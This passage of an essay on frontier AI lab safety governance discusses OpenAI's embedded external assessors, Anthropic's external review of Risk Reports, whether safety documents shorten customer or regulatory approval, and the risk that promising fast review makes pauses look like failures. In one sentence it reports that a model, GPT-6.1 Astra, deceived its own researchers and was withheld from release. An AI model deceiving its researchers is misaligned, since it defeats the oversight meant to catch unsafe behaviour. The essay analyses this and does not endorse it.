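Outsiders can now see more of these reviews. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that assess its models and safeguards from inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

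Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review, which the company calls an experiment. The policy requires a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

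Anthropic may withhold parts of the report from reviewers only for legal reasons, though it can divide the report among several reviewers by expertise. The reviewers also comment on whether the redactions in the public version are justified, which other readers cannot check. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company freely as long as they keep its confidential information secret.

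This kind of outside review should add little delay, because Anthropic can act without waiting for the comments. For the same reason, reviewers may find a serious flaw only after a model is in use. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the trust complete theirs. That timing would give the external review more influence on the decision and make it more likely to delay a launch.

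### Whether safety documents help to sell a model

Safety review could delay a lab's release by a few weeks and still get the product to customers sooner if the lab's safety documents shortened the customers' own checks. No public study appears to have measured this for a frontier lab. Executives such as Daniela Amodei have said that customers value safety, but companies have not published how many weeks a bank or hospital saves by reading a risk report, or how many contracts depended on one.

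There is reason to expect only a modest effect on deployment, because frontier safety policies concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as weapons and sabotage. A hospital that wants help summarising patients' records needs to know how often the model gets a dose wrong and who can see the data, and a report on biological weapons will not contain that information. Banks complain that suppliers explain too little about their models, which suggests that publishing more safety documents has not yet solved this problem.

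The documents may save more time with regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union. Lawyers can reuse existing tests and procedures instead of starting again for each law. OpenAI did not estimate the time saved, and the reuse mainly benefits the lab and its regulators, since a customer could still want to run all its own tests.

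A lab could measure how a more detailed safety report affects sales by comparing how long similar customers took to approve a model before and after the lab published the report. It would have to separate the report's effect from the effects of the model's price and abilities, perhaps by giving the report to a random half of prospective buyers first.

### The argument over promising speed

Labs have a practical reason to describe safety review as a way to move faster. Safeguards need engineers and computing power that product teams also want, but if a launch cannot happen without a safeguard, sales managers also have reason to help finish it. Anthropic hopes that its public safety goals will act as a "forcing function", a commitment that makes staff do work they would otherwise put off, and it considers this a past success of its policy. The ASL-3 safeguards are consistent with that account,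 since Anthropic had them ready when it released Opus 4, though it might also have built them under a policy that never mentioned speed.

Competition strengthens this argument. A safety team that can only delay releases will struggle for support if a rival is about to launch. Anthropic also argues that a lab that falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. If that is right, even people who care only about safety have some reason to keep review quick. But the same reasoning could justify almost any release, since a rival is nearly always close behind. Anthropic seems to recognise this danger, because its policy requires approval from the board and the trust when a decision depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

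The main objection is that promising speed makes a pause look like a failure. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so a review team judged by launch dates would have seemed to fail, even though it did its job by keeping a model that deceived its own researchers away from customers. An employee who has heard for years that good review is fast may also hesitate to ask for another month of testing.

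If executives support a safety team because they were promised it would save time, evidence that it causes delays gives them a good reason to shrink it. OpenAI cut testing from months to days while competition increased, which shows that labs face pressure to shorten review. Nobody has shown that a belief in fast review caused those cuts, and a lab that openly said that review causes delays might have made them sooner.

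The case that internal review speeds up deployment is weakest for the models that worry staff most. For an ordinary product, a company can hope that early checks will prevent expensive repairs. If nobody knows how to control a model, a review can save time only by stopping the project early, in which case the model is not deployed.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before its models passed agreed limits. They say that OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argue that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. If all labs had to stop at the same point, a safety team would no longer need to justify its review by claiming that it speeds up deployment. The proposal does not specify where the first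 limit would be or how a lab would pass it, so for now each lab still bears the competitive consequences of its own delays.
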